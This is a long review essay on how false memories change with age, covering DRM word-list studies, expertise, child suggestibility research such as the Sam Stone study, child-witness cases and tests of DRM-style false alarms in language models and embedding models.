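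The milk example shows that learning can separate things as well as connect them. Knowing about dairy products makes the nine-year-old less likely to confuse the two drinks. So growing knowledge makes a related error more likely when it brings the true item and the false one closer together, but it doesn't make all related errors more likely.

Knowledge of routines can also help and mislead. Rosendaul and colleagues describe a study in which six-year-olds were more likely than four-year-olds to report correctly that a doctor had listened to their heart with a stethoscope. The six-year-olds were also more likely to report this falsely when the doctor had skipped that part of the examination.

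The same reasoning implies that children who know more than adults about a topic, such as the characters in their favourite programme, should have more false memories about it. Rosendaul and colleagues suggest this, but the 2007 experiment compared younger children only with older ones. A related comparison used material that everyone knew well. One of the researchers reports in BOLD's *The bright and dark sides of knowledge* that children relied too heavily on what they knew and had more false memories than young adults. Otgaar and Howe found a similar difference with scenes that had obvious themes. The formula predicts this if everyone has the same gist but adults have better verbatim memory. Giving the invented child the adult's G of 0.8 raises the child's false-alarm rate from 0.30 to 0.66, above the adult's 0.49.

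### Experts and novices

Another way to separate knowledge from age is to compare adults who know different amounts about a subject. Castel, McCabe and colleagues (2007) did this in *The Dark Side of Expertise* with 40 students aged 18 to 23. The students studied a list of 11 animal names that are also names of American football teams, such as *lions*, *ravens* and *bears*. The list left out three other such names, *eagles*, *panthers* and *cardinals*. The students also studied a list of 11 body parts that left out *leg*, *head* and *nose*. Ten minutes later they tried to recall both lists, and then took a 30-question football quiz.

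The 20 students with the highest scores on the football quiz recalled more of the team names they had studied than the other 20 did, but they also falsely recalled more of the three names missing from the list. The two groups didn't differ in correct or false recall of body parts, so it's unlikely that the football experts simply had better memories or guessed more freely. All the students knew words like "lion", but those who knew football could also see them as a set of team names.

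Castel and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which baseball experts and business students made more errors within their own subjects. Interest in a topic may have a similar effect. University College Dublin's *Knowing too much* describes a study in which 489 people read about news events, some of them fictional. They had both more true memories and more false ones about topics that interested them.

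However, an expert may mistake an item for a studied one because it is familiar from elsewhere, without noticing any theme. Johnson, Simpson and Brady (2025), in *The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise*, showed team logos to fans of American football and ice hockey. As in the earlier work, fans made more false alarms to logos from their own sport. But they were no worse at telling studied logos from unstudied ones. They said "yes" more often to both, apparently because they couldn't tell whether a logo felt familiar from the experiment or from years of watching sport. When tested with photographs of games that they had not seen before, fans recognised pictures of their own sport better than those of the other.

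The same thing may have happened in the 2007 experiment. Football fans often come across the word *eagles*, and Castel and colleagues didn't measure how often fans would have produced it after studying an unrelated list. Familiarity alone doesn't explain most DRM false memories, since Roediger and McDermott's students seldom accepted lures whose lists they hadn't heard, but it could explain a good part of the increase in false memories among experts.

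### Teaching children to use categories

Changing how children use their knowledge tests causation better than comparing groups who already differ. Sloutsky and Fisher tried this in *When Development and Learning Decrease Memory* (2004). They showed five-year-olds and adults pictures of animals, told them that a cat had a certain kind of cell, and asked which other animals had it. They then gave both groups a surprise memory test. The five-year-olds were better than the adults at distinguishing the pictures they had seen from new pictures of the same kinds of animal.

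Sloutsky and Fisher concluded that children remembered more detail than adults because the children had compared the animals' appearance, while the adults had noted only that an animal was a cat. The researchers then taught five-year-olds to answer by category, and the children's memory for the pictures fell to about the adult level. Using a category may have lowered V in the formula, the chance of rejecting a new picture by remembering the old ones, as well as raising G.

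Wilburn and Feeney offered a simpler explanation in *Do Development and Learning Really Decrease Memory?* (2008). They found that children looked at the pictures longer than adults did. When children saw each picture for only a quarter of a second, they could still work out which animals shared the property, but they remembered the pictures less well. The children's original advantage may have come from extra viewing time rather than a different way of reasoning. This doesn't directly explain why the training harmed memory, though it would if trained children also spent less time looking. The training experiment is therefore suggestive but not clear evidence that learning categories causes false memories.

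### More accurate and less accurate at once

After studying a list of words similar to *sleep*, adults are more likely than children to accept *sleep* as a studied word, even though it wasn't on the list. Adults are also better at recognising that it is new but similar to the listed words when asked whether it is. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts both trends because a stronger gist trace, or memory of the list's general meaning, should make people more likely to answer "yes" to either question.

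In 2018, Brainerd and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 6-, 10- and 14-year-olds and adults. All participants studied DRM lists. Half of the participants then judged whether each test word was old, and the other half judged whether it was new but similar. Both trends appeared in all four experiments.

The invented child and adult show how this can happen. On the second question, verbatim memory leads people to answer "yes" because remembering the actual words reveals that the lure is new. Gist, a vague sense of the theme, also leads them to answer "yes" because the lure is similar to those words. The acceptance rate becomes V + (1 − V)(G + (1 − G)b), which is about 0.50 for the child and 0.89 for the adult. This assumes that gist never produces a vivid false memory of hearing the lure, since someone with such a memory would deny that the lure was new.

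The result is hard to explain by a greater tendency to say "yes" among older people, because they gave more right answers to one question and more wrong answers to the other. It also suggests that false memories depend partly on how people use gist. The same information that leads an adult to accept *sleep* as a studied word helps the adult decide whether *sleep* belongs with the list.

### Vivid and vague false memories

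Gist can mislead people in two ways. A lure may seem vaguely familiar because it fits the theme, or a person may have a vivid but false memory of hearing it, which psychologists call phantom recollection. Abadie and Rousselle (2023) tried to measure both of these and guessing separately in *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults*.

They told 39 children and 35 adults the theme of each list, such as *forest*, and then presented eight related words. After a digit task lasting a few seconds, participants judged whether each test word had been on the list. If they said no, they also judged whether it was related to the words on the list. Adults falsely accepted 47% of related words that weren't on the list and children 42%, a small but statistically significant difference.

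Abadie and Rousselle used the pattern of answers to estimate how the errors arose. They attribute half of adults' false memories to vivid false recollection, 2% to vague similarity, and the rest to guessing. For children, they attribute 16% to vivid false recollection, 27% to vague similarity, and 56% to guessing.

However, these percentages appear to be shares of all the related words on the test, not of the false memories. For children, 16% and 27% add up to 43%, almost exactly the rate at which they accepted related words. The remaining 56% would be words the children correctly rejected. The model's other estimates support this reading, since they imply that pure guessing led to false acceptance of well under 1% of related words.

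| Estimated share of related words | Age 8–10 | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted because of vivid false recollection | 16% | 46% |
| Accepted because of vague similarity | 27% | 2% |
| Total accepted | 43% | 48% |

On this reading, a little over a third of the children's false memories were vivid, compared with nearly all of the adults'. These figures strengthen the main conclusion that adults have more vivid false memories, but they no longer support a large role for guessing.

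Adults and children were about equally likely to notice that a lure fitted the theme, perhaps because they had heard the theme in advance. When they noticed only this, adults almost always answered correctly that the word was related but new, while children wrongly said it had been on the list nearly four times in ten. But adults were more likely than children to have a false memory that felt real.

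The estimate of 16% for children is very uncertain, and the data are consistent with children having no vivid false memories. Abadie and Rousselle also assumed that nobody rejected a lure by remembering the studied words, so their experiment can't measure how much that ability improves with age. Liu and Brainerd judge the method valid overall but conclude that its test format makes such rejections harder. Still, in an earlier experiment that Abadie and Rousselle describe, vivid false recollection of critical lures also rose with age, from 13% at seven to 31% at 11, and then levelled off, while vague similarity didn't change.

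### Gist-like memories in young children's brains

A recent brain-imaging experiment seems to conflict with the idea that gist matures late. In *Neural correlates and reinstatement of recent and remote memory*, Schommartz, Lembcke and colleagues (2025) taught 49 children aged five to seven and 39 young adults where objects belonged in pictures, such as a fox in a pine forest. They scanned the participants' brains during memory tests one day and two weeks after the first learning session.

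In both children and adults, the patterns of brain activity specific to each scene weakened over time. But only the children developed more general, gist-like patterns in prefrontal areas. The children also forgot more than the adults.

This counts against a crude version of fuzzy-trace theory, in which young children remember details and adults remember meanings. The theory itself holds that both kinds of memory improve with age. Schommartz and colleagues also distinguish the patterns they found from the mature gist that the theory describes for words. In their task, participants repeatedly practised the position of an object in a single picture and didn't have to find a theme linking separate items. A child who has forgotten exactly where the fox was, and remembers only a forest animal in a forest, has a general memory because the details have faded. That is different from hearing *bed*,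 *pillow* and *dream* and working out that they are all about sleep.

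## When do young children have more false memories than adults?

Young children usually have more false memories than adults when someone gives them false information about an event. They can also have more without any suggestion if the theme of the event is obvious to people of all ages. But a false suggestion can mislead older people more if it fits knowledge that they have and young children lack.

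### The usual trend

In a 1993 review by Stephen Ceci and Maggie Bruck, 15 of 18 experiments found that suggestibility fell with age. Otgaar and colleagues later listed 29 articles on experiments in which people witness an event or hear a story, receive false information about it and then take a memory test. At least 26 of the articles found younger participants more suggestible under some conditions, but six of those also found no difference, or the opposite, under other conditions.

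Only eight of the 29 articles included adults, and at least five of those found children more suggestible than adults. The evidence that preschoolers are more suggestible than older children is therefore much stronger than the evidence comparing children with adults.

Otgaar, Howe and colleagues (2018), in *Who is the better eyewitness?*, describe an early example from 1987. Children aged 3 to 12 heard a story about a girl who had a stomach ache on her first day at school. A day later, some heard that she had a headache instead. On a memory test two days later, the 3- and 4-year-olds were the most likely to accept the false detail.

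A child may accept a false detail to please an adult, without remembering it. But in two of the four experiments in the 1987 series, the researchers kept social pressure to a minimum. According to Rosendaul and colleagues, the researchers still found that false information altered the children's memories.

Younger children are also more likely to accept entire events that never happened. Howe and Otgaar describe a study in which researchers told children that a UFO had abducted them when they were four. Seven- and eight-year-olds came to remember the abduction more often than 11- and 12-year-olds.

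### The Sam Stone study

Leichtman and Ceci (1995), in *The Effects of Stereotypes and Suggestions on Preschoolers' Reports*, studied 176 children aged three to six. A stranger called Sam Stone visited their day-care centres. He said hello, said he liked the story the teacher was reading, walked round the room and left after about two minutes without damaging anything.

In the month before the visit, some of the children heard 12 stories in which Stone was kind but clumsy and kept breaking things. Others heard no stories but had four interviews after the visit, with questions that assumed he had ripped a book and dirtied a teddy bear, such as whether he had dirtied the bear on purpose or by accident. A third group had both the stories and the suggestive interviews, and a control group had neither. Ten weeks after the visit, a new interviewer asked every child what had happened, and then asked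 about the book and the bear.

| Answers from three- and four-year-olds | Control | Stories | Suggestive interviews | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said Stone had damaged the item | 10% | 37% | 53% | 72% |
| Said they had seen him do it | 5% | 18% | 35% | 44% |
| Still said so after a gentle challenge | 2.5% | 10% | 12% | 21% |

The five- and six-year-olds made fewer errors. After suggestive interviews, 38% of their answers blamed Stone, compared with 53% for the younger children. Among children given both the stories and the suggestive interviews, 46% of the younger ones and 30% of the older ones accused him before the new interviewer had mentioned either item, while no child in the control group did.

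Many of the errors in the first row of the table are probably not false memories, because the children didn't claim to have seen the damage. They may have been repeating what they had heard. The last row is also an imperfect measure of false memories, because a child who takes back a claim when an adult sounds doubtful may just be trying to please the adult again.

The study had no participants older than six, so it provides no direct evidence about adults. Leichtman and Ceci also assigned treatments by classroom, with only eight classrooms, so some of the gap between groups may reflect the classrooms themselves. Still, classroom differences alone are unlikely to explain a rise from 10% to 72%.

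Leichtman and Ceci then showed videos of three of the children to 119 researchers and clinicians who worked on children's testimony. Overall, they did no better than chance at judging what had happened. The child they judged most credible was a three-year-old who made the most false claims, and the one they judged least credible was a four-year-old who made none. This shows that a very young child's false report can fool experts, but three hand-picked videos can't show how often false reports escape detection or whether they become harder to detect as children get older.

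### Suggestions that fit what people saw

Nothing Stone did during the visit would make a child think of a ripped book. Otgaar and colleagues reasoned that the age trend might reverse if a suggested detail was closely related to what people had seen, as *sleep* is to the words on the bedtime list. For example, they asked adults what they associated with a pistol in a robbery, then made a video that included those things, such as a hat and a black jacket, but no pistol.

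In their first experiment, children aged six or seven, children aged 11 or 12, and adults watched two videos of just over a minute each. One showed an armed robbery in a cafeteria, and the other, emotionally neutral video showed a postman delivering mail. Participants then heard a recorded eyewitness account of each video. One account was accurate, and the other mentioned six details that had not appeared in the video. The second experiment used only the robbery video, with 70 children aged four to 12.

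The third and fourth experiments, with 86 and 158 participants, used a new video of a bank robbery. Half the participants heard an eyewitness account, and the other half answered questions worded as if the false details were true, such as what colour the robber's pistol was. Both groups took the memory test a day later.

The table shows how often participants who received false details later said those details had been in the video. The details were either central to the main theme, such as the pistol, or peripheral to it, such as a laptop in the bank.

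| Video and type of detail | Age 4–6 | Age 6–9 | Age 10–12 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail delivery, central | – | 70% | 80% | 46% |
| Mail delivery, peripheral | – | 30% | 58% | 29% |
| Cafeteria robbery (first experiment), central | – | 12% | 46% | 48% |
| Cafeteria robbery (first experiment), peripheral | – | 58% | 74% | 56% |
| Cafeteria robbery (second experiment), central | 30% | 62% | 57% | – |
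| Cafeteria robbery (second experiment), peripheral | 57% | 72% | 74% | – |
| Bank robbery (third experiment), central | – | 80% | – | 57% |
| Bank robbery (third experiment), peripheral | – | 70% | – | 75% |
| Bank robbery (fourth experiment), central | 66% | 88% | 73% | – |
| Bank robbery (fourth experiment), peripheral | 53% | 70% | 82% | – |

Among children, the reversal is fairly consistent. In all eight rows that include 10- to 12-year-olds, they accepted more false details than the youngest children. In the fourth experiment, the true rise is probably steeper than it looks, because the four- and five-year-olds accepted 23% of unrelated items, compared with 4% for the older groups. Interviewing the children made no clear difference, although Otgaar and colleagues had expected that an interviewer's questions might restore the usual trend, since young children tend to defer to adults.

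The comparison with adults is much less clear. Adults accepted far more of the central details of the cafeteria robbery than six- and seven-year-olds did, but far fewer of the central details of the other two videos. For peripheral details, adults and the younger children differed by five percentage points or less.

Otgaar and colleagues base their conclusions on d′, a score that compares how often people accept false details with how often they accept unrelated items. On this score, adults were significantly more susceptible than children to false peripheral details of the bank robbery and about equally susceptible to false central ones. However, d′ magnifies small differences between rates close to zero. Children accepted 4% of unrelated items and adults 1%, and a rough calculation from the group averages suggests that this gap accounts for most of the adults' higher score on peripheral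 details. Subtracting the rate for unrelated items from the rate for false details would instead make the adults' score eight points higher than the children's on peripheral details and 20 points lower on central ones.

Even the large difference for the cafeteria robbery calls for some caution. Six- and seven-year-olds who heard the accurate account still accepted 42% of the false central details, while those who heard the false details accepted only 12%. It's hard to see why a false suggestion would protect children from a false memory. Each of these groups had only about a dozen children, so chance may have produced much of the difference.

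The emotional content of the first experiment's videos may also have affected the age trend. Averaged across central and peripheral details, the youngest group accepted 50% of the false details about the mail delivery and 35% of those about the robbery, while adults accepted 38% for the mail delivery and 52% for the robbery. But the experiment used only one video of each kind, so the difference could come from anything that distinguished the two events, including how well children knew each situation.

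Otgaar and colleagues count reversals in 12 of the 14 comparisons where they predicted one. They count generously, because two of the 12 are for the mail delivery, where they also say that the rise with age was not statistically significant. The experiments give good evidence that a related suggestion can mislead older children more than younger ones, and some evidence that it can mislead adults more than children.

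Another experiment described in the 2018 article supports the comparison with adults. Two people each looked at a version of the same picture, such as a desk with books and a laptop. Each version contained a related item that the other lacked, but the participants thought the pictures were identical. After the pairs discussed the picture, children and adults were equally likely to report the item that only their partner had seen. When the researchers corrected for a general willingness to say that items had been present, adults were more suggestible than children.

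### Errors that nobody suggests

False memories that come from a person's own associations don't always increase with age either. In *Explaining developmental reversals in false memory* (2007), Brainerd and Reyna gave 6-, 10- and 14-year-olds lists containing members of familiar categories. False memories of unstudied category members and category names increased with age when the words on a list were related in meaning, but decreased with age when the children couldn't relate the words to one another. Nobody suggested the false items in either case, so the source of the errors can't explain the opposite trends.

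Pictures can also produce the usual decrease in false memories with age, without any misleading suggestions. In an experiment that Otgaar and colleagues describe, children and adults looked at scenes such as a beach with sand and water but no towel. Children aged 7 to 8 and 11 to 12 were both more likely than adults to falsely remember missing items such as the towel. The researchers think the pictures made the theme so obvious that the children no longer had to work it out.

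Similarly, in the first of the 2016 experiments, false memories without a suggestion fell with age for the same videos. Among people who heard only the accurate account, six- and seven-year-olds accepted an average of 58% of the missing details, 11- and 12-year-olds 50%, and adults 38%.

The source of the error predicts age differences in false memories less well than whether older people make a connection that young children miss. If only older people connect the missing item with the rest, they are likely to make more errors. If everybody makes the connection, or nobody can, adults are likely to make fewer because they are better at checking their memories. Rosendaul and colleagues give an example in which six-year-olds remembered thieves who didn't fit gender stereotypes more accurately than older children did, because the older children believed more firmly that thieves are men. In the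 Sam Stone study, by contrast, children of all ages who heard the stories about Stone learned the same stereotype, and the younger ones made more errors.

However, this rule is easy to apply after the fact. The same research group explains children's extra errors on some videos by saying the theme was obvious to them, and their fewer errors on others by saying they were less likely to grasp it. A real test requires first measuring what people know, as Ceci and colleagues did when they mapped which animals and foods children thought were similar.

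### How children get better at checking memories

Source monitoring is the ability to tell where a memory came from. Young children are more likely than older ones to think they did something they only imagined doing. Leichtman and Ceci suggest that this may help explain the effect of repeated suggestive questions. Each question may lead a child to picture Stone with the dirty bear, and weeks later the child may mistake that mental image for a memory of the visit.

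Source monitoring improves through childhood and adolescence. Rosendaul and colleagues say it then declines from about the age of 50. Children also learn more about how their own memory works. Older children are better at predicting how many words they will remember and at telling when they have learned a list. Knowing how their memory works can help someone reject a false event, for example by reasoning that they would remember a visitor tearing up a book.

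Knowledge can improve this kind of checking too. Rosendaul and colleagues cite evidence that young children are much better at monitoring their memories of subjects they know well, such as the characters in cartoons they often watch. Learning about a subject can therefore make a false detail both more tempting and easier to reject.

If better checking were the only change, false memories would always decrease with age. Howe and Otgaar point out that source monitoring correctly predicts the decrease in suggested errors but not the increase in errors from people's own associations. To reject the pistol in the bank robbery experiment, for example, participants had to remember that it came from the witness or interviewer and not from the video. Older children should be better at this than four-year-olds, yet they accepted the pistol and other false details more often.

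### The 2008 debate

In a comment on the 2008 review by Brainerd and colleagues, Simona Ghetti proposed that developmental reversals depend on the growth of both phantom recollection, which would make false memories more common with age, and the ability to edit out false memories, which would make them less common. Abadie and Rousselle's later finding that adults have more vivid false memories than children fits the first part of her proposal. If the second part is right, the reversal should shrink when people have the time and a strong reason to check their memories.

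In a more critical comment, *What is false memory development the development of?* (2008), Mark Howe challenged the idea that false memories increase because children learn to connect the meanings of separate items. He proposed associative-activation theory instead.

In *Understanding Developmental Reversals in False Memory* (2008), Brainerd, Reyna and colleagues welcomed Ghetti's ideas but rejected Howe's criticisms. They argued that earlier experiments contradicted three predictions of Howe's theory. In their view, the two theories differ mainly because fuzzy-trace theory has two opposing processes, verbatim and gist memory, while Howe's has only one.

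This difference matters most when false memories decrease with age. Stronger and faster associations can explain an increase, but they can't explain why adults were less likely than children to falsely remember the missing beach towel. Something else must improve with age, such as memory for the original details or for where an idea came from. Howe and Otgaar now include source monitoring among the factors that affect false memories. Because their account now involves more than one process, it is harder to choose between the theories from age trends alone.

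### What this means for child witnesses

According to Brainerd and colleagues, court rulings have treated the decline in false memories with age as settled science. The Association for Psychological Science quotes Brainerd and Reyna as calling the legal assumption that children are inherently more prone to false memories "no longer scientifically tenable". They are right that children aren't inherently more prone, since whether false memories rise or fall with age depends on the kind of error. This doesn't mean courts should trust children more than adults, because having fewer false memories of one kind doesn't make a witness more accurate overall, and young children also remember less of what did happen.

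The evidence supports paying more attention to how people have questioned a child than to the child's exact age. In the Sam Stone study, suggestive interviews and stories together raised three- and four-year-olds' false answers by 62 percentage points, while the gap between the younger and older children after suggestive interviews alone was 15 points. Children in the control group, who had only neutral interviews, gave largely accurate accounts after ten weeks. *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* cites research finding that open invitations to describe what happened produce the most useful reports from children.

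Leichtman and Ceci designed their study with a real case in mind. At a trial in Texas, a girl testified that she had seen a man named Macias with blood on his shirt and a weapon in his hand. Her mother had often told her that he was a bad man, and interviewers had repeatedly asked her suggestive questions. Several years later, she said that the questions had confused her and that she had wanted to help the adults. Her statement led to a stay 12 days before Macias was due to be executed, and he eventually went free.

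In cases without suggestive questioning, the issue is whether a witness's own expectations could have supplied the disputed detail. Otgaar and colleagues found 29 cases involving interviews with children in Dutch court decisions from 2017, 18 of them about repeated events. They argue that older children are more likely to add false details to memories of repeated events because they know better what usually happens. This is plausible, but a child of any age who has lived through the same thing many times may also know the routine well.

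The DRM task can't yet measure how prone a particular witness is to false memories. In the 2016 experiments, people who falsely remembered more words also tended to accept more suggested details, but the correlations were weak, mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. The 2018 article cites newer research that found no meaningful relationship between DRM errors and other kinds of false memory.

In another Dutch case, a six-year-old girl said she had seen her father stab her mother to death. A psychologist for the defence argued that she had formed a false memory on her own, because children are especially prone to them. Otgaar, writing a report for the prosecution, found no signs of suggestion and replied that young children can be less likely than older people to form false memories spontaneously. The judge accepted the girl's account and sentenced the father to 18 years in prison. Otgaar's reply was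 a good answer to the defence's generalisation about children, but an average difference between age groups doesn't show that this girl's memory was true.

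## Do larger language models misremember word lists?

When researchers put a DRM list in a language model's prompt, larger models usually accept fewer critical lures than smaller ones. In people the trend is the opposite, with adults accepting more lures than children. However, a model can look back at the list in its prompt, while a child has to remember words that an experimenter read aloud.

### Tests with the list in the prompt

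The most direct comparison of model sizes comes from a 2025 draft of *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis and colleagues, 2026). It tested two sizes each of Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2, using 12 DRM lists and 168 questions.

The 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 answered 79.8% of the questions about critical lures correctly, and the 27-billion-parameter version answered 100% correctly. Llama 3.1 improved from 93.2% with 8 billion parameters to 98.9% with 70 billion. People get about 30% right, which fits Roediger and McDermott's 1995 study, where students accepted 72% to 84% of the lures.

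The questions also covered control words, which show whether a model can do the task at all. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 did badly on these, so its answers about lures are weak evidence about false memory. The difference between the Llama sizes is also uncertain. The 12 lists have only 12 critical lures, and the 5.7-percentage-point difference is smaller than the effect of an error on one lure, so a single list could account for it.

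Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models through the Lens of Cognitive Psychology*, followed Roediger and McDermott's second experiment more closely. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 eight lists of 15 words, told it to act as a participant in a memory experiment, and asked it to label 48 test words as old or new. Half of the test words came from the lists. The rest were the eight critical lures and 16 words connected with four other lists that the model hadn't seen.

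GPT-4.1 recognised every studied word. It also accepted 11.4% of the critical lures and 5.3% of the other new words, so being related to a studied list raised acceptance by about six percentage points. Cao and colleagues count this as a human-like false memory effect. The effect is in the same direction as in people but much smaller. In the original experiment, hearing a list raised acceptance of its lure from 16% to 72%, a difference of 56 points.

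Cao and colleagues also tested Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion, and both rejected every lure. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4.1, but it is almost certainly much larger than either, so here the largest model made the most errors. This seems to contradict the results for Gemma and Llama 3.1.

The three models differ in much more than size, though, because three different companies trained them. The instruction to act as a participant may also have mattered, since GPT-4.1 was probably trained on many descriptions of the DRM experiment and may have imitated a person who falsely remembers *sleep*. Comparisons within one family of models are a better guide to the effect of size.

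Even that effect may have disappeared in newer models. Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on all 24 of Roediger and McDermott's published lists, and it rejected every lure. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, got the same result from six models with 3 billion to 34 billion parameters. Because the smallest of these models made no errors, larger ones can't make fewer, and this version of the task no longer shows any trend with size.

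These perfect scores may partly reflect familiarity with the test. The lists have been public since 1995, so a model may have learned from its training data that *sleep* is the trap in the bedtime list. Larger models are probably more likely to have learned this, which could produce a size trend unrelated to memory. New lists would avoid the problem. *From vector spaces to DRM lists* describes software that automatically generates lists to induce false memories in people, and researchers could use similar software to test models.

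### Why a list in the prompt is a weak test

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and stores numbers for every token in a cache. When it reaches the word *sleep* in the question, a mechanism called attention compares *sleep* with each earlier token and gives the most weight to the closest matches. Cao and colleagues note that some parts of a model, called induction heads, find earlier text that matches the current text and copy what came next.

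Attention can find an exact match if *sleep* was on the list, and otherwise finds only related words, such as *bed* and *dream*. Verbatim rejection is therefore nearly perfect, which removes the reversal in fuzzy-trace theory's formula, however well the lure fits the gist.

The human equivalent would be a recognition test with the printed list still on the desk. People would probably make few errors, and adults probably fewer than six-year-olds because they read better. In the real task, people have only their memories. *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* notes that people accept critical lures even when told not to, and in some conditions as often as they accept studied words.

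Gemma 2 therefore probably improved with size because the larger model was better at reading its prompt. The improvement doesn't show whether the larger model's greater knowledge made the lures more tempting, because a model that nearly always checks the list correctly will reject lures however tempting they are.

Attention fails when a prompt contains enough similar material. Ray Barman and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 a prompt containing facts and similar competing facts. The model retrieved the right fact almost every time with fewer than 100 competitors and almost never with more than 200. A standard DRM list has 15 words, which is far too short to cause this failure.

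Cao and colleagues produced false alarms in another way. They gave a model invented objects and locations, pairing each object with one to 20 locations, and then tested it on the original pairs and on new combinations of the same names. As the number of pairings grew, the model still recognised nearly all the original pairs but accepted more of the new combinations. The total number of facts also grew, from 20 to 400, so the errors could come from the longer prompt as well as from the overlap.

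People also make more errors of this kind when the facts they study overlap more. But the names in Cao and colleagues' experiment were nonsense, so the model couldn't have learned associations between them in training. These false alarms show that a list in the prompt can confuse a model, but not that knowledge makes the confusion more likely.

### Taking away the exact words

Afendulev and colleagues found a way to make a model answer without its record of the exact words. They used hybrid language models, which keep two records of a prompt. The attention cache holds an entry for every token, so it grows with the prompt. The recurrent state is a fixed-size set of numbers that the model updates as it processes the prompt, so a long prompt must fit in the same space as a short one.

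The researchers gave each model a list, saved its attention cache and recurrent state, and then removed one of them before giving it the question. One list was *bed, rest, pillow, dream, blanket, tired, night, snore, nap*, and the question was whether the exact word *sleep* had been on it. The model output "no" with only the attention cache and "yes" with only the recurrent state.

They then ran this test on 100 lists that were related to the word in the question but didn't include it, 100 lists that were unrelated to the word, and 100 lists that contained it. Each list had eight to ten words. The table shows how often each model said the word was on the list.

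| Model and parameters | Cache only: critical lure | Cache only: unrelated word | State only: critical lure | State only: unrelated word | State only: studied word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 0% | 0% | 87% | 10% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 1% | 0% | 89% | 1% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 29% | 20% | 29% | 1% | 48% |
| Falcon-H1, 3 billion | 5% | 1% | 45% | 0% | 72% |
| Falcon-H1, 7 billion | 60% | 56% | 99% | 18% | 99% |
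| Falcon-H1, 34 billion | 32% | 11% | 72% | 0% | 100% |

With both records in place, all six models rejected every lure and every unrelated word, and accepted at least 97% of studied words.

The state-only results look much more like human false memory. Every model accepted far more lures than unrelated words, so the missing cache didn't simply make them accept every word. Several accepted lures almost as often as studied words. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 accepted 87% of lures and 98% of studied words, while students in Roediger and McDermott's first experiment accepted 84% and 86%.

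The cache-only results are less consistent. The two smaller Qwen models and the smallest Falcon rejected nearly all the lures, as expected of a model that has the exact words. But the 7-billion-parameter Falcon accepted 60% of lures and 56% of unrelated words, which mostly reflects a general tendency to answer yes.

The rate of false memories from the recurrent state doesn't rise steadily with model size in either family. In Qwen3.5, it is almost 90% for the two smaller models and 29% for the largest. In Falcon-H1, it rises from 45% to 99% and then falls to 72% as the models get larger. With only its recurrent state, the largest Qwen also accepted fewer than half of the words that were on the list, so its low rate of false memories isn't a sign of an especially accurate memory.

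These figures are also less precise than one would expect from 100 lists. The researchers took their lists from Roediger and McDermott's material, and Ray Barman and colleagues count only 24 published lists, so many of the 100 presumably share a critical lure. The researchers also ran the test three times for each of the four smaller models but only once for each of the two largest, whose results matter most for identifying a trend with model size.

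The main caveat is that the model normally updates both records together and never learns to work with only one, so some errors after a record is removed may come from the unfamiliar state rather than from what the remaining record contains. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge this and tried to address it by combining the cache from one prompt with the recurrent state from another, so that both records came from normal reading.

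In that experiment, each prompt contained a small dictionary and an instruction to answer in a particular language. The models' answers combined the dictionary entry from one prompt with the language from the other, in at least 99% of cases for the two models the researchers studied most closely. This supports the view that the cache holds specific items while the recurrent state holds something more general. But the experiment didn't involve critical lures, so the false memories in the table come only from models with a record missing.

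The cache corresponds only loosely to verbatim memory, and the recurrent state only loosely to gist. The recurrent state carries instructions about language and style as well as the meaning of a list. It also leads to errors based on parts of words. The researchers made 200 lists that each contained both halves of a missing compound word, such as *sunflower* and *moonlight* for *sunlight*. Using only its recurrent state, the smallest Qwen3.5 accepted 32% of the missing words. When only one half of the missing word appeared in the list, it accepted 18% or 5%, depending on which half.

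### False alarms in word embeddings

Some researchers have looked for false memories in embeddings rather than in a language model's answers. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Researchers often measure this similarity by the angle between two embeddings. The cosine of that angle, called cosine similarity, is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction.

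In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) used BGE-large, an embedding model that turns each word into 1,024 numbers, to embed the words and critical lures of the 24 published lists. They counted a test word as remembered if its similarity to the list reached a threshold. They tried thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and chose 0.82 because no unrelated words reached it. At that threshold, they counted 14 of the 24 critical lures as remembered, a false-alarm rate of 0.583.

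The researchers compare this with a human rate of about 55% and say they didn't adjust the threshold to match it. But 55% is the rate at which Roediger and McDermott's students recalled the lure without having seen it. The embedding test is closer to a recognition test, and the students accepted many more lures when tested that way. The threshold is also a convention, as the researchers say, and a different one would have given a different rate.

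*The Price of Meaning*, by the same team, repeated the test with a threshold of 0.864 and again got 0.583. A second embedding model, MiniLM, which uses 384 numbers per word, accepted five of the 24 lures at a threshold of 0.82. The larger embedding made more false alarms, but the two models also differed in training and threshold, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size or establish a developmental reversal.

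Figures in *The Geometry of Forgetting* suggest that the lures can be distinguished from studied words, although the paper describes them as geometrically indistinguishable. Studied words have a similarity of exactly 1, apparently because the method compares each test word with the closest word on the list, which for a studied word is itself. In the four lists with published figures, the lures score between 0.82 and 0.84, so a threshold of 0.9 would accept all the studied words and reject all four lures.

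The same table gives each of the four lists a false-alarm rate of 0.583. Each list has only one critical lure, so its own rate could only be 0 or 1, and this column probably repeats the overall rate.

*The Price of Meaning* has a better argument that false alarms are hard to avoid. It applies to systems that score each word with a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding, for example by measuring its similarity to the average of the whole list. A lure whose embedding is exactly halfway between those of two words gets a score halfway between theirs. If *bed* scores 0.90 and *dream* scores 0.86, the lure scores 0.88, so any threshold that accepts both words also accepts the lure.

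A lure doesn't have to be an exact average of the studied words for this to work. Suppose every studied word beats the threshold by at least *m*, and the lure is within a distance *δ* of some weighted average of those words. If the weights in the score have a total length of one, then:

Lure's score ≥ threshold + *m* − *δ*

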